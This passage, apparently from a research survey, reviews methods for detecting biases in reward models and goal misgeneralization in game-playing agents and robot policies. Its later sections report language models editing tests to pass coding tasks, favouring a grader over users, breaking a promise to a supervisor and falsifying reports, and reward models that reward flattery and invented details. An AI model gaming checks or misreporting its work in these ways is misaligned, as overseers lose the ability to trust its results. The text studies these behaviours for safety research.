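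In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to express the criteria of two OpenAI reward models as scoring rubrics. They favoured rubrics that let a second model reproduce the reward model's preferences. One reward model learned from raters similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric ranked concrete deliverables above accuracy, and favoured a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise. The other learned from experts, and its rubric penalised invented details and long menus of options. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast does not come from the raters alone.

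Rubrics for the ordinary-user model matched about 76 per cent of its choices on new pairs. This shows only that the rubrics predict the model's choices, since the reward model may be responding to something that usually accompanies confidence.

Checking the comparison data for such patterns isn't enough either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open-weight reward models and traced some of their biases to the language models they were built from.

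### Rewriting a text twice

The simplest measurement compares the average score of responses that have an attribute with the average score of those that lack it. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that responds only to spelling will appear to reward positive sentiment. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead aim to measure the average treatment effect of an attribute W:

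effect(W) = E[ R(x, y with W) − R(x, y without W) ]

Here R is the reward model, x is the prompt, and the two versions of the response y differ only in W.

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so a language model has to write the version with the feature changed. GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, nearly always corrected typos too, even when told to change only the feature. One film review began with a vowel, was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would attribute the whole 2-point rise to the first letter, although the spelling corrections may have contributed.

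RATE has the rewriter change the text back, then compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the review began with a vowel again, had clean spelling and scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. More generally, suppose the attribute adds *a* to the score and typos subtract *t*. An original with both scores *a* − *t*, the first rewrite has neither and scores 0, and the second has only the attribute and scores *a*. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the attribute's true effect, *a*, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite gives *a* − *t*.

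Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the side effects and another that depends on everything else. The first condition fails if the rewriter adds an example whenever it lengthens a text and cuts one whenever it shortens a text, because the estimate then includes the value of the example. The second fails if a reward model responds to sentiment only in well-spelled texts, because two well-spelled rewrites will then show an effect that the misspelled originals would not.

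To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews beginning with a vowel. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE stayed near zero. They then used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, because its scores should hardly depend on length, and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison showed a growing effect of length, the single rewrite drifted below zero, and RATE again barely changed. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

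For the method to work, the attribute has to make sense for the text. For example, when GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it produced the phrase "frustratingly square".

### Length and the information it carries

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison estimated a much larger effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. They also examined a reward model from NCSOFT, designed to remove several biases, including length, from an earlier model, FsfairX. By RATE's estimate, the NCSOFT model improved on length less than it first appeared to, and the changes may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

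A test for length bias must compare answers with the same content, because longer answers often contain more relevant information. An answer that covers four causes of a war is longer than one that covers two, and a reward model that scores it higher may be right. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each relevant fact and 0.5 for every hundred words. In a dataset where each extra hundred words brings one extra fact, an answer that is a hundred words longer scores 2.5 points more. If the tester adds a hundred words without adding a fact, the score rises by 0.5, and only this part is bias. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train reward models on response pairs constructed to separate length from content.

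Matching content is difficult because nobody can lengthen a text and change nothing else. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o expanded a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives into explanatory sentences, which a beginner might well find more useful. Their estimate therefore combines the effect of length with the effect of the added material. The effect of length alone is even smaller than they report if that material raises the reward, and larger if it lowers it. Padding that adds no content also wastes the reader's time, so it should probably lower the ground-truth reward, and a reward model whose score stays the same already rates the padded text slightly too high.

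### Searching for attributes nobody listed

RATE measures an attribute that the tester has already thought of. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a fixed list of attributes, and looks for edits that reverse the model's choice between two responses. Several newer methods generate candidate attributes automatically. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to search for its own failures. *BiasScope* (2026) covers language models that act as judges. It adds known biases to the judge's inputs, collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes, and has another model extract new candidate biases to validate.

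Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use an evolutionary search. A language model proposes attributes that seem to raise the score, based on sampled responses and their scores. Rewriters then produce two versions of each response, one with the attribute and one without. Because both versions are rewrites, the side effects of rewriting that they share cancel, much as in RATE. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's average score while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it more than half the time. The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations and repeats. The final tests use three rewriters from different companies, because a result that holds for all of them is less likely to be peculiar to one rewriter.

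The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, a benchmark of prompts with better and worse responses. Of 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 passed for both the reward model and the judge. One was flattery, which raised Skywork's scores when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and the response praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism. Another was triple spaces between words. The search that found it began with a response that happened to contain a typo. Typos and repeated words lowered the score, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it. A related attribute, specific details about events that never happened, raised the average score by 2.52, and the judge preferred the version with these details only 16 per cent of the time.

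### Patterns in labels and patterns in models

*UNMASK* looks for shortcuts in stages. In the discovery stage, a language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The programs run on the whole sample, and a statistical test on one part of it checks whether each pattern is associated with a label. The validation stage repeats the test on the rest. The causal stage edits each surviving pattern out of texts, uses a program to check that it is gone, and uses a second language model to confirm that the correct label is unchanged. The trained model counts as using the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

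*UNMASK* applied all these stages to a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first two stages reduced 625 candidate patterns to 10. BERT, an older language model, used nine of these, and its successor RoBERTa used six. The pattern with the strongest statistical association, a word like "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, failed the test for both models. The test was probably too small to detect the dependence, since it had only 27 usable edits and the pattern's average effect of 7.4 points was larger than that of two patterns that passed for BERT.

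Redundant evidence explains another null result, in which none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns that *UNMASK* could test in film reviews passed the causal stage. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so it left other evidence of that sentiment in place, and a classifier that uses many redundant words would hardly react to losing one.

*UNMASK* ran only discovery and validation on RewardBench 2, separately on each of six subsets. The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

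| Subset | Patterns that passed | Example | Response more often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Math | 4 | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
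| Precise_IF | 0 of 95 | – | – | – |

These patterns are properties of the benchmark's labels, because the experiment involved no reward model, although *UNMASK* describes them as known reward-model biases. In Focus, the pattern is the reverse of the familiar length bias. A reward model that favoured long answers would score badly there, and one that simply marked them down could score well without assessing their content. The refusal pattern in Safety may not be spurious, since refusing is often the right response to a request for someone's personal information. The empty result for Precise_IF, which covers exact instruction-following, may mean that the subset contains no surface cues, or that its cues are ones a short program cannot express, such as tone.

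### Explanations that have to survive an edit

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation describes a single behaviour, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". To check an explanation, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score. Further training uses explanations that pass both checks as preferred examples and those that fail as examples to avoid.

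He and colleagues then tested three explanations for each of 300 new response pairs. The table gives the percentage that passed both checks. The RewardExplainer results are for its best version on each reward model, and the fixed list is Jiang and colleagues' method.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21 | 36 | 48 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 23 | 35 | 41 |
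| RM-Mistral-7B | 19 | 38 | 45 |

Even after training, more than half of the explanations failed, although the standard is lenient and counts any movement in the expected direction. If edits moved scores up and down at random, a quarter of irrelevant explanations would pass both checks. He and colleagues did make random edits for comparison, but used them to judge the quality of the rewriting, not to measure how far scores move by chance.

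One of their examples of a successful explanation involves two wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a response that worked through the steps and reached v = 24, and 2.4 to one that just gave v = 4. Adding step-by-step working to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing it from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both checks and the reward model had disagreed with the human rater. For RM-Mistral-7B, another language model grouped the results into six biases:

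- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, prestigious wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated

They then trained the reward models on pairs in which the worse response showed one of the biases. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of reward-hacking cases rose from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the biases accounts for about 2.5 points of the gain. The corresponding advantage was 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for Skywork.

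### From a moved score to a rewarded attribute

All these tests rely on an inference from "the score moved" to "the model rewards this attribute". It needs five premises:

1. **The edit changed the attribute.** A program can check a word count or a phrase. When a human reviewer audited 100 of *UNMASK*'s accepted edits, the pattern was gone in 98. No program can recognise flattery reliably, so testers depend on another language model's verdict.
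2. **Nothing else that affects the score changed, or the other changes cancel.** The correct label survived in 94 of the same 100 edits. By default, though, *UNMASK* removes all the patterns it finds in a text together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them.
3. **The score moved further than it would after an irrelevant edit.** RewardExplainer's checks leave this open.
4. **The edited texts resemble those the reward model will score in use.** Wang and colleagues found that putting an answer into list form changed Skywork's score by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A test on the broad mixture alone would have missed the dependence.
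5. **The name of the attribute fits what changed.** He and colleagues illustrate assertive wording by changing "can expect" to "should expect". A higher score after that edit might reflect assertiveness, or only the word "should". Expressing the attribute in several unrelated ways would help to decide.

If all five hold, the model rewards the attribute on average in texts of that kind. Reber and colleagues caution that it is unclear how this sensitivity carries over to a chatbot trained on the reward.

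Whether the attribute is a bias still depends on what the designers want. Wang and colleagues rely mostly on the judge to decide this, followed by a manual check. One of their ten confirmed biases is suggesting that people who believe a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress. Skywork scored responses higher with the suggestion and the judge preferred them without it, but some developers would want it included.

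## Running a policy in environments it was not trained in

Editing a stored input shows how a policy responds to a single frame. When the policy runs in a changed environment, each action affects the next input, so its mistakes can accumulate or cancel out. Suppose a new background changes the action in 5 per cent of frames. A policy that recovers from these mistakes may still finish nearly all its runs, but one that fails after a single mistake will complete a 50-step run only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Tests on edited frames can't distinguish these two policies, because the frames come from earlier runs and don't include the situations that follow a mistake.

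Running a policy requires a simulator or a real robot. A failed run is also harder to interpret than a changed output, because the policy may be unable to act competently in the new environment, or it may be competently pursuing an unintended goal.

### Environments that separate two goals

In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) cites the result as a case of misalignment, because the agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Both goals required the same behaviour in training, so the score could not show which one an agent had learned. A tester can tell them apart by moving the coin to the middle of the level and checking whether the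 agent stops there or runs on.

A level with a moved coin is a distinguishing environment, one in which the intended goal and a suspected substitute call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this exact. Let V(π; θ) be the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ, counted either by the true goal or by the substitute. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute is also best for the true goal:

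argmax over π of V_substitute(π; θ) ⊆ argmax over π of V_true(π; θ)

A level is distinguishing if at least one of the best policies for the substitute goal loses more than a chosen amount, C, of the true reward there. The main example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a possible substitute goal. Moving the cheese usually creates a distinguishing level, but not always. If the only route to the corner leads through the cheese, a mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese anyway.

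A few training levels that distinguish the right goal from a substitute may not be enough to teach the right goal. Suppose these levels make up a share α of the training levels, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this policy.

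Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three maze games, then tested the trained policies on 256 distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse in the corner game kept pursuing the wrong goal until α reached about 10 per cent. The result was the same in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. In a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent the error. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun, but they had not tried smaller shares.

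### Loss of skill and pursuit of another goal

A low score on distinguishing levels doesn't show why the policy failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also scored the policies by the substitute goal. The failing policies did well on ordinary levels and earned a high substitute score on the distinguishing ones, so they could still navigate but were heading for the wrong place. Scoring both goals gives four possible results:

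| Score for the true goal | Score for the substitute | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The policy does not pursue this substitute |
| Low | High | The policy competently pursues the substitute |
| Low | Low | The policy has lost skill, or pursues a goal nobody scored |
| High | High | The environment does not separate the two goals |

The middle two rows look the same in tests that record only the true score. In the Atari table-tennis game Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues altered the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Agents trained on the normal game with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on the altered one. Agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so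 it was no harder to learn. The agents trained on the normal game evidently relied on the opponent's paddle, but they didn't necessarily have the wrong goal. An agent that tries to return the ball and uses the opponent's paddle to locate it would fail in the same way.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied this approach to 32 variations of 17 Atari games. They overwrote parts of the console's memory to change colours, remove enemies or stop moving objects, mostly making the games easier. They tested several kinds of trained agent, running each agent for 30 episodes per game, and every kind did worse on the variations. Agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels and choose actions with decision trees had the smallest overall drop, 20 per cent. IMPALA, a pixel-based method, still averaged above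 expert human level on the variations.

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people practise one game each, then play both the original and a variation. Across 15 games, people's scores rose on 13, fell slightly on one and fell markedly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changed the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based methods lost more. However, Blüml and colleagues had picked variations that most agents did badly on and that they expected people to cope with, so the comparison shows that large gaps exist, but not how large the typical gap is.

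Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, since greater difficulty can't explain the drops in score. But a game that is easier for people can still require a skill that the agent never learned. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and can earn points by punching monkeys. When they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, the average human score rose from 2,344 to 12,200, while the PPO agents' score fell from 1,838 to 0. PPO agents trained from the start without these dangers also scored 0. The original agents had probably never learned to reach the joey, so their score of 0 doesn't show that removing the monkeys disrupted a skill they had. Training a fresh agent on the variation is therefore a useful check, although it is informative mainly when the fresh agent succeeds.

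### Measuring preferences between objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, recorded what agents pursued as well as whether they succeeded. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had a single training goal, and another 96 had a second training stage, usually with a different goal. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects that included some colours and shapes never seen in training. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first or reached neither within 200 steps. These measurements help distinguish an agent that has lost its skill, which often reaches neither object, from one with a different goal, which reliably reaches the other object.

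The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and applied the Bradley–Terry model, using these scores in place of rewards. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had only learned to reach one object at a time.

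Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Goals from the first training stage also persisted after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature less than it otherwise would have. A tester who looks only at the final training stage could therefore miss a substitute that came from an earlier one.

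Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the model, training on one object raises the value of others that share its features, and some features count more. Suppose shape has a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, and the agent starts with no preferences. After training on a red cross, the model gives a blue cross 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 of the red cross's value and a red ring 0.2. The fitted model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. Such a model could suggest which substitutes to test for, but the evidence so far comes from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed for each training history.

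### Altered cameras, scenes and instructions

When a robot follows written instructions, a tester can tell lost skill from a wrong goal by checking whether the robot carries out an instruction other than the one it was given. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot runs from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

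Xing and colleagues ran a controlled version on a real robot arm with π₀, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the policy often carried out the first. Human observers scored this tendency, called the "shortcut degree", separately from success. The shortcut degree was 0.6 and the success rate was 0.2. After Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut degree fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 0.75.

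They explain the effect by how much the viewpoint reveals about the task. Suppose two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no tasks, and within each dataset the viewpoint and task vary independently. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 if one variable reveals nothing about the other and 1 if each determines the other, is then

I = 4 / (4 + H)

Here H is the total variety within the datasets, calculated by adding the entropies of viewpoint and task, in bits, for each dataset. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, H = 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, H = 8 and I falls to one third. But variety helps only if it is independent of the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoint, success in unfamiliar combinations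 fell to zero.

Their simulated experiments also show why success rate alone is a poor measure of whether a policy relies on a shortcut. As the training data improved, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so for a time their success rate stayed at zero even though the shortcut had weakened.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, found the same kind of task substitution in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. They trained policies on one group of tasks seen from the left and another seen from the right, then tested them with the views swapped. The ordinary policy never completed the task it was given, but it often performed the wrong task competently, with a shortcut degree of 0.73. Their policy, DILL, which learned to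 predict aspects of the future scene that don't depend on its appearance, had a success rate of 0.58 and a shortcut degree of 0.05.

The same researchers also report success rates on LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes. The table gives percentages for some of the policies.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
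| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| Base policy with augmented data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score nearly the same on the original tasks, but their scores differ considerably under sensor noise. All three published policies failed almost every time when the camera was changed. These failures could be due to task substitution or to the robot misjudging distances from the new angle, and success rates don't distinguish between the two. DILL's training data included changes in viewpoint, appearance and image quality, so the tests were more familiar to it than to the published policies. But the base policy was trained on the same additional data and did much worse than DILL under every change except lighting, where the gap was smaller.

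Another extension of LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO, alters instructions as well as scenes. Changing the instructions tests whether the robot uses the words at all. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) describe how a policy that has only picked up a bowl in training may grasp it when told to push it, because the noun alone was enough to predict the action. They tested for two related failures on a real robot, with 50 trials for each. An object near the wrist camera diverted the ordinary policy in 68 per cent of trials. In the other test, the policy failed to detect that its gripper had closed on nothing in 82 per cent of trials. After training with added distractors, more detailed instructions and relabelled segments of failed or random runs, these rates fell to 20 and 24 per cent.

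Adding distractors alone to the training data reduced the first failure rate to 36 per cent but left the second at 80. Relabelling segments alone reduced the second to 44 per cent but left the first at 64. Ordinary task success rose by similar amounts, from 42 per cent to 52 with distractors and 56 with relabelling, so it would not have shown that the policies had improved in different ways.

### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

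A language model can learn to seek high scores from its grader, the program or model that evaluates its outputs during training, instead of serving its users. The two goals produce the same behaviour wherever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

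The simplest method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. In one example, a user asked for an odd number while metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. But models can disbelieve such statements or recognise them as a test. In other examples, models chose the user's preference because they thought the test rewarded that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the beliefs into the models, using thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents that present a fictional situation as fact. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so that the model can't copy a described behaviour.

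Teaching a model only about the grader isn't enough. If it learns that the grader likes one coding style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

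R is the share of outputs that use f. If 80 per cent of the first copy's outputs use f and 30 per cent of the second's do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both the grader and users has a gap near zero. For most comparisons the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

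The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weaker training and to the original model's tendency to favour the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

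The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints just absorb the documents better, since that should have affected the other choices too.

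Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

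The left-hand column shows that the late checkpoint's behaviour depends much more than the early one's on what it believes the grader rewards. In the right-hand column, the late checkpoint looks more honest, so a tester who ran only that condition could conclude that further training had improved the model's honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid negative consequences.

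A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The models didn't always recall the documents during complex tasks, and the researchers had to refine their training procedure extensively before it worked reliably. If a new model shows no gap, its behavior may not depend on the grader, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. The evidence that training increased the tendency comes from a single run of one model family.

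### "It passed the variations, so it learned the goal"

Blüml and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only on the original game is likely to be aligned with the intended goal if it solves enough variations of the game. This is reasonable only if, in at least one variation, pursuing the goal requires different behavior from pursuing whatever substitute the agent might have learned.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent learned to seek the coin, a 30 per cent chance that it learned to run right, and a 20 per cent chance that it learned to seek anything yellow. The tester moves the coin around, and the agent always reaches it. This rules out running right, so the probability that the agent seeks the coin rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent. More levels with the coin in new places won't raise that probability further, because the coin is yellow in all of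 them. To distinguish the two remaining possibilities, the tester has to consider that colour might matter and create a level with a different yellow object.

A policy can pass these tests because it ignores the camera, as it can with edited inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore pair changes that should leave the action the same with changes that should alter it in a known way, such as moving the target. A policy must respond correctly to both to score well.

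An automatic search can reduce the number of substitutes testers have to imagine. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied training methods in which a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the policy has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best achievable score. This search works without specifying the substitute. In the corner game, all these methods trained the mouse to pursue the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method, which could edit levels and used the exact best achievable score, worked in all three games even at 0.001 per cent.

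The same search could test a finished policy, but it can find only levels that its generator can produce. When the original levels contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them, so someone still had to let the cheese's position vary. The search also needs a reliable true score in unusual levels. In the game with keys and chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary random levels when it had to estimate the best achievable score from experience.

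For large robot datasets, the possible substitutes are especially uncertain. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they showed shortcuts exist but did not identify which correlations the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use. A model that acts to satisfy its grader poses a different problem, because it can pass any number of varied tests if it correctly infers what each one rewards. Højmark and colleagues expect that training in more varied situations may not remove this tendency, for the same reason.

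Test variations need to separate the goal only from substitutes that will conflict with it in deployment, because the others do no harm. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level the CoinRun agent will ever play, running right works as well as seeking the coin. To choose the variations, testers therefore have to predict which situations the policy will meet.

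## Gradient and occlusion maps of policies and rewards

A tester has to suspect a particular feature before editing an input or building a test environment. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, can suggest candidates. It scores each part of an input by its effect on the output, and researchers usually display the scores as bright patches over the image. These maps are easy to make and don't require a list of features. But experiments have often failed to support the common interpretation of a bright patch over an object as evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

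### Two kinds of map

A gradient map uses derivatives. Suppose the input s is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and r is a learned reward. The score of the i-th number is

gᵢ = |∂r/∂sᵢ|

The partial derivative of the reward r with respect to one input number is the rate at which r changes when that number changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. For a policy, the derivative is taken of an action's probability, or of the score the network gives that action, instead of r.

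An occlusion map removes information from one region at a time:

oₖ = |r(s) − r(s with region k blurred or covered)|

Blurring a region of an image mostly removes information about exactly where things are. Occlusion also works on text. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with the reward model's padding token and records how much the reward falls. It then uses these drops to divide the reward among the tokens.

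Both kinds of map measure output dependence at a single input, but they can disagree. Suppose a car's probability of braking is 1/(1 + e^(5 − 10b)), where b is the brightness of the brake light, from 0 to 1. With the light fully on, the probability is 0.993 and the gradient is only 0.07, because the curve is nearly flat there. Covering the light lowers the probability to 0.007, so the occlusion map clearly shows a dependence that is barely visible in the gradient map.

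Occlusion scores depend on what replaces the covered region. Suppose a learned reward is 0.2x + 0.8z and covering a feature replaces its value with 0. For an option with x = 1 and z = 0.1, covering x lowers the reward by 0.2 and covering z lowers it by 0.08. The map therefore ranks x above z, although z has four times the weight.

The gradient of this reward is 0.2 for x and 0.8 for z at every option. It is the same in the square, where the misplaced weight is harmless, as on the disc, where it is harmful. The calculation ignores which options are available, so the map can't show whether a dependence does harm.

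### Maps of learned rewards

Michaud and colleagues made gradient and occlusion maps of learned rewards. They trained networks to reproduce a known reward on an expert's runs, which should be easier than learning a reward from people. In their grid world, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The learned reward takes two images as input, one from before each move and one from after it. It needs both to calculate the reward correctly, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it.

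The gradients were much larger for the second image than for the first. The researchers guessed that the network checked only whether a goal was visible after the move, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested this with inputs made by hand:

| Image after the move | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
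| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Strongly negative |

The network had learned to penalise visible goals. The map showed which image to investigate, but establishing this rule required the handmade inputs.

This rule also explains why policies trained on the reward still did well with two goals. The learned reward was slightly negative while both goals were visible and about 0 when the agent covered one, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do.

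The same researchers trained rewards for the Atari games Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The occlusion map was brightest on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. Breakout's score display updates one step after the reward arrives, too late to help predict it. In Seaquest the display updates immediately, so the network can predict the reward from any change in the digits without being able to read them.

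Hiding the display left the outputs of the Breakout reward unchanged and made those of the Seaquest reward much noisier, as the maps had suggested. The researchers then trained policies with and without the display and measured the game reward they earned:

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
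| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the score hurt even the policies trained on the true reward, so the last column gives the fairer comparison. In that column, the Seaquest reward did better without the score display it had relied on. The table gives one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so the improvement may be due to chance. Still, the collapse a tester might have predicted from the map did not happen.

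Michaud and colleagues explain that the maps treat all changes in output as equally important. Doubling a reward doubles every score on its gradient map without changing which policy is best. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the output, but it changes what the agent should do.

### Claims about game-playing agents

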